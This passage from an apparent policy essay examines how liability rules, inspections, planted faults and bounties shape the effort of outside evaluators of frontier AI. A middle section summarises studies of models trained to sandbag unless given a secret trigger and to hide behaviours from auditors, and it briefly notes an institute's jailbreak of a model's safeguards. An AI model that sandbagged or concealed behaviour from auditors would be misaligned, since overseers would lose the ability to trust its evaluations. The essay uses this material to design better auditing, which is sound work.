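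An invented example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose an evaluator can read a sample of a developer's incident records for $2,000. There is a 10% chance that the sample contains a warning sign, which the evaluator would then have to investigate for $60,000. Reading the sample therefore costs it an average of

$2,000 + 0.10 × $60,000 = $8,000

Assume that the sign appears only when the model has a serious flaw, that the investigation would reveal the flaw, and that a missed flaw has a 20% chance of surfacing later and leading to a lawsuit for $2 million. If the evaluator is liable only for signs it actually saw, it can avoid the lawsuit by not reading the records, and saves $8,000 on average. If it is also liable for signs that a careful evaluator would have seen, not reading them costs it an average of

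0.10 × 0.20 × $2,000,000 = $40,000

and reading them is much cheaper. Under this stricter rule, the evaluator has reason to read the records whenever the damages would exceed $400,000.

The stricter rule works only if someone can say what a careful evaluator would have read. French judges could say this in the PIP case because TÜV's certifiers had told investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit. Evaluators of frontier AI have fewer established practices, and a court would have to rely on expert witnesses from a very small field.

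The EU responded by specifying what certifiers must check. Its medical devices regulation, adopted in 2017 and applied since May 2021, requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years. The notified body must take samples of the product and check that the quantity of raw material matches the number of devices made. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen point out that Schmitt had said TÜV should do these things. The new rules remove the reward for skipping those checks and would probably have caught PIP. A manufacturer hiding something else could still pass, so the general duty to follow up evidence is still necessary. The regulation sets no rules on when patients can sue the certifier.

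### Extinguishers, shoes and seals of approval

American courts have let injured people sue product testers. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a man hurt by an exploding fire extinguisher sued Underwriters Laboratories, which had tested and approved the design. A federal court in Delaware refused to dismiss the claim before trial. It relied on section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law. Under that section, someone who takes on a service for one person, and should recognise that it is necessary to protect others, must perform it with reasonable care. A person physically harmed by a tester's carelessness can sue if the carelessness increased the risk, if the tester had taken over a duty that its client owed the victim, or if someone relied on the tester's work.

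The principle covers unpaid services too, so an evaluator like METR could not escape it by refusing fees. But courts generally limit the duty to what the tester took on. This encourages careful work within the specification, but also encourages the tester's lawyers to keep it narrow. An evaluator that volunteers to examine a new danger may take on a further duty, and could then be sued for examining that danger badly.

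In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried the seal of approval of *Good Housekeeping*, a Hearst magazine. A California appeal court let her sue Hearst for negligent misrepresentation, because the seal implied that the magazine had taken reasonable steps to check the product. The court did not accept that Hearst had guaranteed the shoes, as a manufacturer might. Under this rule, an endorser can protect itself by checking more or by endorsing less. An AI evaluator that endorsed less would mislead readers less, but it would do no extra testing.

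Courts can also hold whoever writes a specification responsible. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict that a trade association was partly responsible for a patient's HIV infection because its 1984 standards had not called for a screening test that might have caught the contaminated blood. Three years later, a California court reached the opposite conclusion about the same association. The New Jersey approach would give a developer or standards body a reason to widen a test list it knows is too short, but it could also lead a cautious association to stop writing standards.

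### Ships that should not have sailed

Classification societies are private organisations that inspect ships and certify that they meet technical rules. Shipowners choose and pay them, but cargo owners, insurers and governments rely on their certificates. Courts in Britain and the United States have largely protected the societies from liability.

In 1986 the cargo ship *Nicholas H* developed cracks in its hull. A surveyor for a Japanese classification society first recommended permanent repairs in dry dock, but after the owners objected, he let the ship continue with temporary ones. It sank about a week later with cargo worth some $6 million. In *Marc Rich v. Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), Britain's highest court assumed that the surveyor had been careless but still ruled, by four votes to one, that the society owed the cargo's owners no duty of care. Lord Steyn, who gave the leading opinion,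 pointed out that international rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, and that making societies liable too would add another layer of insurance. He also worried that societies would become defensive and might refuse to survey the ships that most urgently needed it.

Two years earlier, in *Sundance Cruises v. American Bureau of Shipping*, a US appeals court had ruled against the owner of a cruise ship that hit a rock and sank. The owner had sought $264 million from the society that had certified the ship for a fee of $85,000. The court thought that nobody would agree to insure a ship for a fee of about one three-thousandth of its value, and that an owner cannot use a certificate to hand over its own responsibility for keeping the ship seaworthy.

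French courts again reached the opposite result. The tanker *Erika* broke apart off Brittany in December 1999 and spread heavy fuel oil along the coast. The courts convicted the Italian classification society RINA of causing pollution through negligence, along with the ship's owner, its manager and the oil company Total. They found that RINA had carelessly renewed the ship's certificate despite signs of corrosion. The Cour de cassation upheld the convictions in 2012, with joint damages of about €200 million.

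The table lists what each rule encourages a certifier to do, not how certifiers behaved afterwards.

| Case | Rule | Behaviour it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| *Schmitt*, as German courts applied it | The certifier must act on evidence, and the victim must show what it knew or should have known | Acting on obvious warnings, but not searching for hidden ones |
| PIP in France | The certifier must notice anomalies in records it checks | Reading those records carefully, and perhaps opening fewer |
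| *Hempstead* and section 324A | The tester must do with care whatever it takes on | Careful work on a narrow task |
| *Hanberry* | The endorser must have reasonable grounds for its endorsement | Checking more, or promising less |
| *Marc Rich* | The society owes cargo owners no duty | Surveying risky ships, with no legal reward for extra care |
| *Sundance* | The shipowner cannot pass its losses to the society | Owners looking after their own ships |
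| *Erika* | The society pays if it carelessly renews a certificate | Refusing a certificate when a surveyor has seen damage |

None of these rules gives a certifier much reason to test for a danger that nobody has suspected. They differ mainly in how they treat warning signs that were already available to the certifier. The surveyor of the *Nicholas H* could tell that the ship was cracked without searching further, and RINA's surveyor could see rust. Liability is better suited to making an evaluator act on signs like these than to making it look for unsuspected dangers.

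### Does the threat of a lawsuit make testers careful?

Company audits provide some evidence that auditors work harder to avoid mistakes when they expect to pay for them. Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg (2008) compared American audits done before companies first sold shares to the public with audits of the same companies afterwards. The law exposes auditors to greater liability for the earlier audits, and for those audits the auditors charged more and the companies reported their earnings more cautiously. The comparison isn't perfect, because a company's circumstances also change when it goes public.

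Medicine provides evidence of the cost of liability. Kessler and McClellan (1996) studied elderly Americans hospitalized with serious heart disease. When states adopted reforms that directly limited doctors' liability, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5 to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Some of the care must therefore have protected doctors more than patients.

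An AI evaluator afraid of lawsuits could waste effort in the same way. It might run every well-known benchmark because a jury would ask about any it had left out, and avoid an unusual test that would be hard to justify in court if it went wrong. This would be worse than the waste in medicine, because patients who have an unnecessary scan usually still get the treatment they need, while an evaluator with ten days must give up other tests to run the defensive ones.

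### Who would pay if an AI evaluator missed something

Little public information exists about how developers and evaluators divide liability today. OpenAI's published contract excerpts don't cover it, and most agreements are private. A contract also binds only the parties to it. OpenAI could promise not to sue an evaluator, or to pay its legal costs, but that promise would not prevent a member of the public injured by the model from suing the evaluator.

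The first state laws on frontier AI concentrate on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows only the state's attorney general to seek civil penalties against large developers. The Illinois audit requirement also places its main duty on the developer. Anyone suing the auditor would probably have to rely on general principles like the one in section 324A, which covers only physical harm. Investors or businesses that lost money would face stricter limits on who may sue.

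Some proposals would use an outside assessment to protect the developer from liability. An early version of SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have given a developer a defence against some injury claims if an approved private body had certified its model. This would have made a certificate valuable and created more work for evaluators. But developers would have had an incentive to look for the certifier that examined models least closely, and victims who could no longer sue the developer might have sued the certifier instead.

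Most specialist evaluators could not pay large damages. METR's $71 million in commitments is about a third of the imagined total for the PIP implants, and donors gave it for research. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that people who can't pay more than they own have no reason to worry about losses above that amount, and so take too little care. If the evaluator in the example about incident records had only $300,000, the threat of a $2 million lawsuit would cost it $6,000 on average (0.10 × 0.20 × $300,000). Reading the records costs $8,000, so on financial grounds alone it would not read them.

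People at a nonprofit may care about losing its entire budget more than this calculation allows, since they would lose their jobs and the work they believe in. That could make them more careful, or make them refuse the assignment. Accenture could survive a judgment that would close METR, so unlimited liability would favour large consulting firms over the specialists most likely to look further without being asked.

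### Insurance, caps and protection for extra tests

Insurance would let a small evaluator compensate victims. The EU already requires notified bodies to carry it, unless the state takes on their liability. But an evaluator with full cover no longer pays for its own mistakes, so the insurer should make it bear part of the loss or raise its premium after poor work. In the example, an evaluator that had to bear the first $500,000 would still have reason to read the records, provided it could pay that much. An insurer could also inspect the evaluator's methods before agreeing to cover it. But the insurer might ask for a standard checklist, because it can verify that a checklist was followed more easily than it can verify good judgement.

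A cap on damages would make insurance cheaper and keep one mistake from destroying an evaluator. German law caps what a listed company's auditor owes its client for ordinary negligence at €16 million per audit, with no cap for gross negligence. Even with a much lower cap of $1 million, ignoring the incident records would cost the evaluator $20,000 on average, more than twice the cost of reading them. That cap would not make the extra week of open-ended testing worthwhile. Paying for the week works better, because a cap high enough to motivate the testing by itself would drive small evaluators out of the market first.

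The third option is a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to promise not to sue independent researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research. Contracted evaluators need the same promise for tests beyond the protocol, which a developer might otherwise call a breach of contract. They also need some protection from legal claims by the public. Without it, an evaluator that runs an extra test and misses a flaw may be in a worse legal position than one that never ran the test.

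This protection should not cover everything done with good intentions. An evaluator that attacks a stranger's computer network during a test has harmed someone who never agreed to take part, and should be liable for it. The protection also should not cover an evaluator that runs an extra test, dislikes the result and leaves it out of the report.

### A rule that rewards looking further

The best rule for evaluators gives them a short list of places where they must look and makes them liable for ignoring what a careful person would have noticed there. The list might include samples of the model's successful runs, the developer's record of safety incidents and any concerns employees have raised. An evaluator could not defend itself by saying it had never looked at them. It would also be liable for ignoring a warning sign it noticed anywhere else. But it would not be liable if a voluntary test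 missed a flaw, as long as it described the test honestly.

Under this rule, an evaluator gains nothing by deliberately overlooking problems during the required work and takes on little legal risk by doing more. The remaining weakness is that a voluntary test can reveal a warning sign that the evaluator must follow up at its own expense. A paid allowance for follow-up work, like the one in the sample scope clause, removes most of that cost.

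A legislature would have to limit the public's claims, but the parties can settle the rest between themselves:

> The Evaluator is liable for failing to investigate or report a warning sign that it noticed, or that a careful evaluator would have noticed in the tests and records listed in Schedule A. Its duty to investigate ends when it has used the follow-up allowance and reported what remains unresolved. If a test it chose to add fails to reveal a flaw, the Evaluator is not liable for that failure, provided it described the test honestly. Its total liability will not exceed the sum in Schedule E. The Developer will pay in advance for insurance up to that sum and will cover third-party claims above it. These limits do not apply if the Evaluator concealed a finding or deliberately avoided one. The Developer will not bring a claim over any test that stayed within the limits in Schedule D.

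A developer should protect its evaluator, even though it hired the evaluator to criticise it. The developer built the model, decides whether to release it and earns the money from it, so it is the better party to bear a very large loss. The court in *Sundance* took much the same view of shipowners. A pooled fund would be a better source of the insurance premiums than the developer, because a developer that pays one year can decline to pay the next.

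The rule would still have drawbacks. Lawyers for both sides would try to lengthen the short list, and evaluators would spend time recording why they had dismissed minor oddities. Some evaluators would still leave the field, particularly academics whose universities will not accept any legal risk. In such a small field, losing even two or three organisations could do more harm than a badly drafted liability clause. A government could reduce this risk by starting with a low cap and limiting liability to warning signs that the evaluator can be shown to have seen. It could add the stricter standard once evaluators have agreed on what careful work includes.

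## Checking whether the evaluator looked beyond the protocol

Liability rules and paid weeks of testing change little if nobody can tell whether the evaluator did the work. Most people can judge only from the published report, and a clean result can follow a thorough search or no search at all. A firm's record of discoveries is also a poor guide to whether it searched. If an extra week has a 10% chance of revealing a serious flaw, as in the earlier worked example, a firm that searched properly in ten evaluations would still have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of finding nothing in any of them. Readers can learn more from what the evaluator tried.

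### Signs of a search in the report

The most direct sign that an evaluator looked beyond the protocol is a test that the client did not request. When the UK's AI Security Institute attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI supplied the harmful requests about hacking. The institute's experts found a single trick that worked on all of them and built software to keep applying it through long conversations, although they could have just tried familiar tricks on each request. But readers can recognise extra work only if they can see the original specification. Even then, a client could omit a routine test from the specification so that the evaluator could add it and look enterprising.

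An evaluator usually requests access because it has a question in mind. If Transluce publishes OpenAI's refusals, as it has promised, readers will therefore learn something about what Transluce wanted to investigate as well as what OpenAI withheld. But an evaluator could fake curiosity by requesting something no developer would hand over, such as a copy of the model. An empty list of refusals is also ambiguous, because the developer may have granted every request or the evaluator may have made none. Readers could tell which if the list also included granted requests, with the reason for each.

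Figures for effort are harder to interpret. OpenAI wants reports to state the number of attempts, the tokens, the elapsed time and the cost, along with how many answers the model's refusals spoiled. These figures would reveal an evaluator that did almost nothing, but not one that ran the same test a thousand times. In *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort*, Liu and Matsuno (2026) similarly distinguish between financial auditors' hours, which a regulator can count, and their rigour, which it cannot directly observe. A list of the different ideas an evaluator tried, with the hours spent on each, is better evidence than a total.

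An evaluator that reports that scores were still rising when the computing budget ran out must have compared at least two budgets, which a specification with one fixed budget would not require. However, scores on a hard test will often still be rising if the budget is small enough, so an evaluator can stop early and present the incomplete results as candour. The report should explain who set the limit and what the next step would have cost, because stopping looks like indifference if more computing would have cost $500, but not if it would have cost $500,000.

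Open questions can also be padding. "Further research is needed" fits any report. A useful open question comes with a test that could answer it and the reason the evaluator did not run it. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose a stricter rule in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*. For every record that supports a conclusion, the auditor should declare whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the auditor excluded and why. They describe a company that checked thousands of public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because the records, though genuine, might have covered only the beginning of the content, usually because the software had reached a limit of about 8 megabytes. An AI evaluator whose software cuts off long transcripts could likewise miss whatever the model did at the end.

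AEF-1 gives evaluators a common format for some of these disclosures. But a language model can write a convincing log of imaginary tests in minutes, so a checker also needs evidence that the evaluator did not write. The checker can compare the log with the developer's server records, which usually show when and how much an outsider used the model.

### Re-examining some of the reports

A back-check that only repeats the protocol will catch false results, but it won't show whether the evaluator did only what the protocol required. To catch an evaluator that skipped the open-ended part, the checker has to read the log and transcripts, compare them with the developer's records, rerun a few of the tests, and ask the testers why they chose those tests.

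The penalty must be large enough to outweigh the chance of escaping. If a firm cares only about money,

penalty > saving from skipped work / (share of reports re-examined × chance of catching a shortfall)

Suppose skipping the extra week saves the firm $60,000, the commissioner re-examines one report in five, and a re-examination catches a shortfall half the time. The penalty must exceed $60,000 / (0.20 × 0.50) = $600,000. That is more than the firm's $400,000 fee, so withholding the fee would not be enough. If the commissioner re-examines one report in three, the penalty must exceed $360,000, and withholding the fee would be enough.

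The commissioner could instead ask a second team to search the model from scratch and penalise the firm if that team finds a serious flaw. In the earlier example, only one model in ten has such a flaw, so even a perfect search would expose only 10% of the firms that skipped the week.

| Share of reports re-examined | Penalty needed if the checker reviews the work and catches half of shortfalls | Penalty needed if a second team searches for missed flaws |
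|---|---|---|
| One in five | $600,000 | $3 million |
| One in three | $360,000 | $1.8 million |
| Every report | $120,000 | $600,000 |

Judging a firm by a fresh search also confuses bad luck with laziness, since a diligent firm can miss a flaw that the next team finds. Reviewing the firm's work is fairer and needs a much smaller penalty. If each review costs $60,000, reviewing one report in three adds an average of $20,000 per evaluation, or 5% of the fee. For small evaluators that could never pay $600,000, frequent checks are a better deterrent than large penalties.

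Checkers make mistakes too. If they wrongly find a shortfall in 5% of the honest reports they examine, the penalty when one report in five is checked rises to about $667,000, and an honest firm loses an average of $6,700 per report. The firm should therefore be able to answer the accusation before anyone penalises it.

Losing a client worth $1 million would be a large enough penalty in every row for reviewed work. But the developer decides whether to rehire the firm, and may not mind that it skipped the week. A regulator or a pooled fund that allocates future work could make the threat of losing work credible.

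The evaluator also must not know in advance which reports someone will check. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, studied the inspections that large accounting firms carry out on their own audits. Staff could often predict which audits the firm would inspect and concentrated their effort on those. After a good rating, they returned to their earlier level of effort. The Gujarat experiment avoided this problem by choosing readings at random and repeating them without notice. Whoever commissions an AI evaluation could choose reports at random after receiving them, provided the developer had agreed to keep the tested model version available for a few months.

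Developers have made few promises of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that OpenAI's framework did not explicitly commit the company to having outsiders replicate any evaluation, except as part of a deeper assessment requested by its own Safety Advisory Group.

### Planting a fault for the evaluator to find

A commissioner can train a hidden fault into a model, leave the fault out of the specification and see whether the evaluator notices. Because it planted the fault, the commissioner knows there is something to find.

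Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic tried a difficult version of this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests unless their input contained a secret trigger. The other three did not deliberately underperform, but the team gave two of them strange habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. An earlier exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025) inspired the design but did not include such decoys.

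A second team of three or four people had to identify the underperforming models. In its first 160 person-hours, the team read transcripts, questioned the models and examined their internal signals, but it judged only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three models that weren't underperforming. It was confident that only one model was fit for release, and that model was hiding its abilities.

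The team then had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training that same model on a single correct example raised its scores so sharply that the team now identified it as underperforming. The team's final score was still only two out of five. The team ran out of time for further training. According to later analysis, that training would probably have exposed the second underperforming model and shown that one of the others was not underperforming.

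The score comes from one team whose opponents had set out to fool it, so it doesn't indicate how evaluators perform in general. It does show that people who know there may be a fault, and want to find it, can still miss it. A commissioner should therefore not conclude from one missed fault that an evaluator did only what the specification required.

Several planted faults would give much better evidence than one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a diligent evaluator finds each fault 60% of the time, and an evaluator that tests only what the protocol requires finds it 10% of the time by chance. The diligent evaluator would miss a single fault 40% of the time, too often for one miss to prove anything. It would miss all three of three faults only 6% of the time, compared with 73% for the other evaluator. The commissioner would first have to measure how often a diligent evaluator finds these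 faults, by giving them to a team it knew was trying.

It should also include clean models, because an evaluator that calls every model faulty will never miss a fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that auditors publish their false alarm rate alongside their detection rate. Scoring can also distort how confident evaluators say they are. To win, Taylor's searchers had to be at least 90% confident about each underperforming model, and Taylor and colleagues think the searchers probably exaggerated their confidence.

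*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 test models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. They then had an AI investigator examine each model 16 times with each set of tools and make ten guesses about what was wrong.

| What the investigator could use | Share of runs in which it identified the behaviour |
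|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and summaries of tests from 106 prepared scenarios | 30.9% |
| Conversation and a helper model that wrote varied openings for the tested model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation and an attempt to make the model more honest by altering its internal signals | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't need access to the model's internal workings, but in the earlier exercise, success depended on permission to train the models. The access an evaluator needs therefore depends on the fault, and someone who plants a fault should first confirm that the evaluator has enough access to find it. The investigator in *AuditBench* was a fairly small AI model that often failed to use good evidence, so skilled people might benefit more from internal access than it did.

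The prepared scenarios are the closest thing in the study to a fixed protocol. Using them, the investigator identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but a behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37, down from 60 with ordinary conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the scenarios mostly involving opportunities for high-stakes sabotage.

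Testing evaluators with models like these would measure their skill, but an evaluator that knows it is being tested will try harder than usual. To measure ordinary effort, the commissioner has to hide the fault inside a real evaluation, and the evaluator then loses scarce days investigating an artificial problem. To take up less of the evaluator's time, the commissioner can instead add an invented but alarming incident to the records the developer supplies, see whether the evaluator asks about it, and reveal the truth before the evaluator writes its report.

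### Why several evaluators can miss the same thing

Hiring more evaluators, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends, seems a natural remedy. How much a second evaluator adds depends on how different its methods are. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, shared tools cause every evaluator to miss a fault together with probability γ, and otherwise each misses it independently with probability *q*. The chance that the fault escapes *k* evaluators is

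γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

Adding evaluators quickly shrinks the second part but leaves the first unchanged. If each evaluator misses 10% of faults and γ is 4.6%, two evaluators together miss 4.9% and ten still miss 4.6%. Two evaluators whose misses were independent would miss only 1%.

Ghanem and Al-Bander derived the 4.6% from an experiment on AI judges, and it is the largest value that fits the results. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. With an average correlation ρ between their errors, *n* judges are worth

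n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected of independent judges. Where they agreed unanimously they were right 91% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a milder version of the problem, with ten judges worth about 3.5, and reports that changing the model family or the instructions did not remove the shared errors.

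These judges were answering short questions, not evaluating a frontier model, so the exact figures may not carry over. But evaluators increasingly use AI to read transcripts, as the investigators of the Hugging Face incident did. If two organisations use the same model to pick out suspicious passages, the second report may add little to the first. Using a rival company's model helps less than one might expect. Having people read a sample should help more, as should using a simple program for anything it can check.

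People can share blind spots too. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether programs written separately would fail independently. The 27 versions, all written to one specification, failed together far more often than chance would predict. The problem is worse when a fault lies outside an AI evaluator's specification. If every evaluator keeps to the same specification, γ is effectively 1, and ten evaluators are no more likely to find the fault than one.

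A commissioner who can fund two evaluations should give one evaluator the fixed protocol and the other a broad claim to test. The evaluator testing the claim should draft its findings before seeing the other's work.

### Inspecting the evaluators

Someone has to run the back-checks. After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The board inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and publishes its findings. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

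The evidence on the PCAOB is mostly encouraging. Some foreign governments have kept its inspectors out, so Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, could compare auditors open to inspection with auditors that were not. Those open to inspection more often reported serious weaknesses and doubts about whether their clients would survive. *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* found that the PCAOB's reports distinguished good auditors from poor ones, but found no evidence that the profession's older system of peer review did. That is a reason not to leave AI evaluators to inspect one another.

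The board's effect on individual audits is mixed. Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018) describes research by Daniel Aobdia, who had access to the board's private data. After inspectors criticised an audit, the firm spent 9% more hours on that client the next year, and its partners spent 20% more. But 72% of inspected audits passed, and in those cases quality fell the next year and hours fell the year after. Aobdia suggests that an auditor makes the most profit by working exactly to the standard, as long as the client does not care about extra work. Passing an inspection seems to encourage auditors to do this, which is the equivalent of letter-only testing by an AI evaluator.

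Unlike other auditors, those who specialised in a particular industry did not cut back after passing an inspection, perhaps because clients hired them for better work. An AI inspectorate could help clients who want a thorough evaluator find one by publishing examples of good work beyond the protocol as well as shortcomings. Aobdia also recommends some unpredictability, such as random inspections, so that a firm that has passed cannot assume it will go uninspected the following year.

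Inspections can produce more paperwork instead of better audits. *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth*, an earlier version of Aobdia and Petacchi's study, concludes that the extra effort under weak inspection programmes probably went into excessive documentation. Accountants have a related complaint about the PCAOB's own inspections. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry group, analysed 4,668 inspected audits from 2009 to 2022 in a piece published by the directors' association NACD. The board found about 31% deficient, but under 1% led to a major correction of the accounts. The group fairly concludes that a deficiency is not an audit failure. However, the figures do not show that the missing work was unnecessary, since a poor audit of accurate accounts does no visible harm.

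The inspector may also be too lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) reports that the share of the four largest firms' inspected audits with serious deficiencies fell from 20% to 8% in one year. By then the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board, had replaced most of the board's members and cut its budget. The author suspects that the inspectors became more lenient but acknowledges that this is speculation, because the internal process is secret. Outsiders could notice the improvement only because the law requires the board to publish a report on every inspection. An AI inspectorate should have the same duty to publish, especially because it would have to recruit from the few organisations it inspects.

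Brundage and colleagues suggest that, until a government creates one, companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public analysis of how good audits are. A funder could begin with back-checks on a few volunteers.

### Paying for what evaluators find

The advantage of a bounty, as with the earlier bonus for confirmed flaws, is that nobody has to observe effort. It could deter a firm paid $60,000 for an extra week from doing only the token $10,000 of work. Suppose the client cannot drop the firm and a finding still earns the firm $200,000 in reputation. A proper week is then worth $20,000 to the firm and a token week $52,000. The proper week is nine percentage points more likely to reveal a serious flaw, so a bounty of more than about $356,000 ($32,000 / 0.09) would make the proper week the better choice. Because only one proper week in ten produces a finding, the bounty would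 cost an average of about $36,000 per evaluation.

It is hard to decide which flaws should earn a bounty. If minor flaws earn $5,000 each and a firm can find 20 in a week, it makes $100,000 from trivia, compared with an average of $36,000 in bounties from the serious search. Paying nothing for minor flaws removes the incentive to collect them but gives the firm more reason to exaggerate their severity. With $356,000 at stake, an evaluator might set up an unrealistic test in which the model is almost certain to misbehave, so whoever confirms a flaw would also have to judge how much it matters.

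A bounty for the contracted evaluator would break OpenAI's rule on pay, and the AI Evaluator Forum would also bar any reward that depends on an evaluator's findings. Such rules mainly guard against paying evaluators for favorable findings, while a bounty would pay them for reporting problems. But an evaluator that earns more by reporting problems is not neutral either, and a developer could use the bounty to discredit a sound report.

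Paying outsiders avoids the conflict. The contracted evaluator keeps its fixed fee, and after the release a fund pays anyone else who finds a serious flaw that the evaluation missed. This would also make it riskier for the evaluator to test only what the specification requires. If the bounty raised the chance that someone traces a missed flaw to the firm from 20%, as in the original example, to 60%, the loss needed to justify the extra week would fall from $3.5 million to about $1.2 million. However, bounty hunters cannot test a model before its release, so the public will already be using it when they find the flaw.
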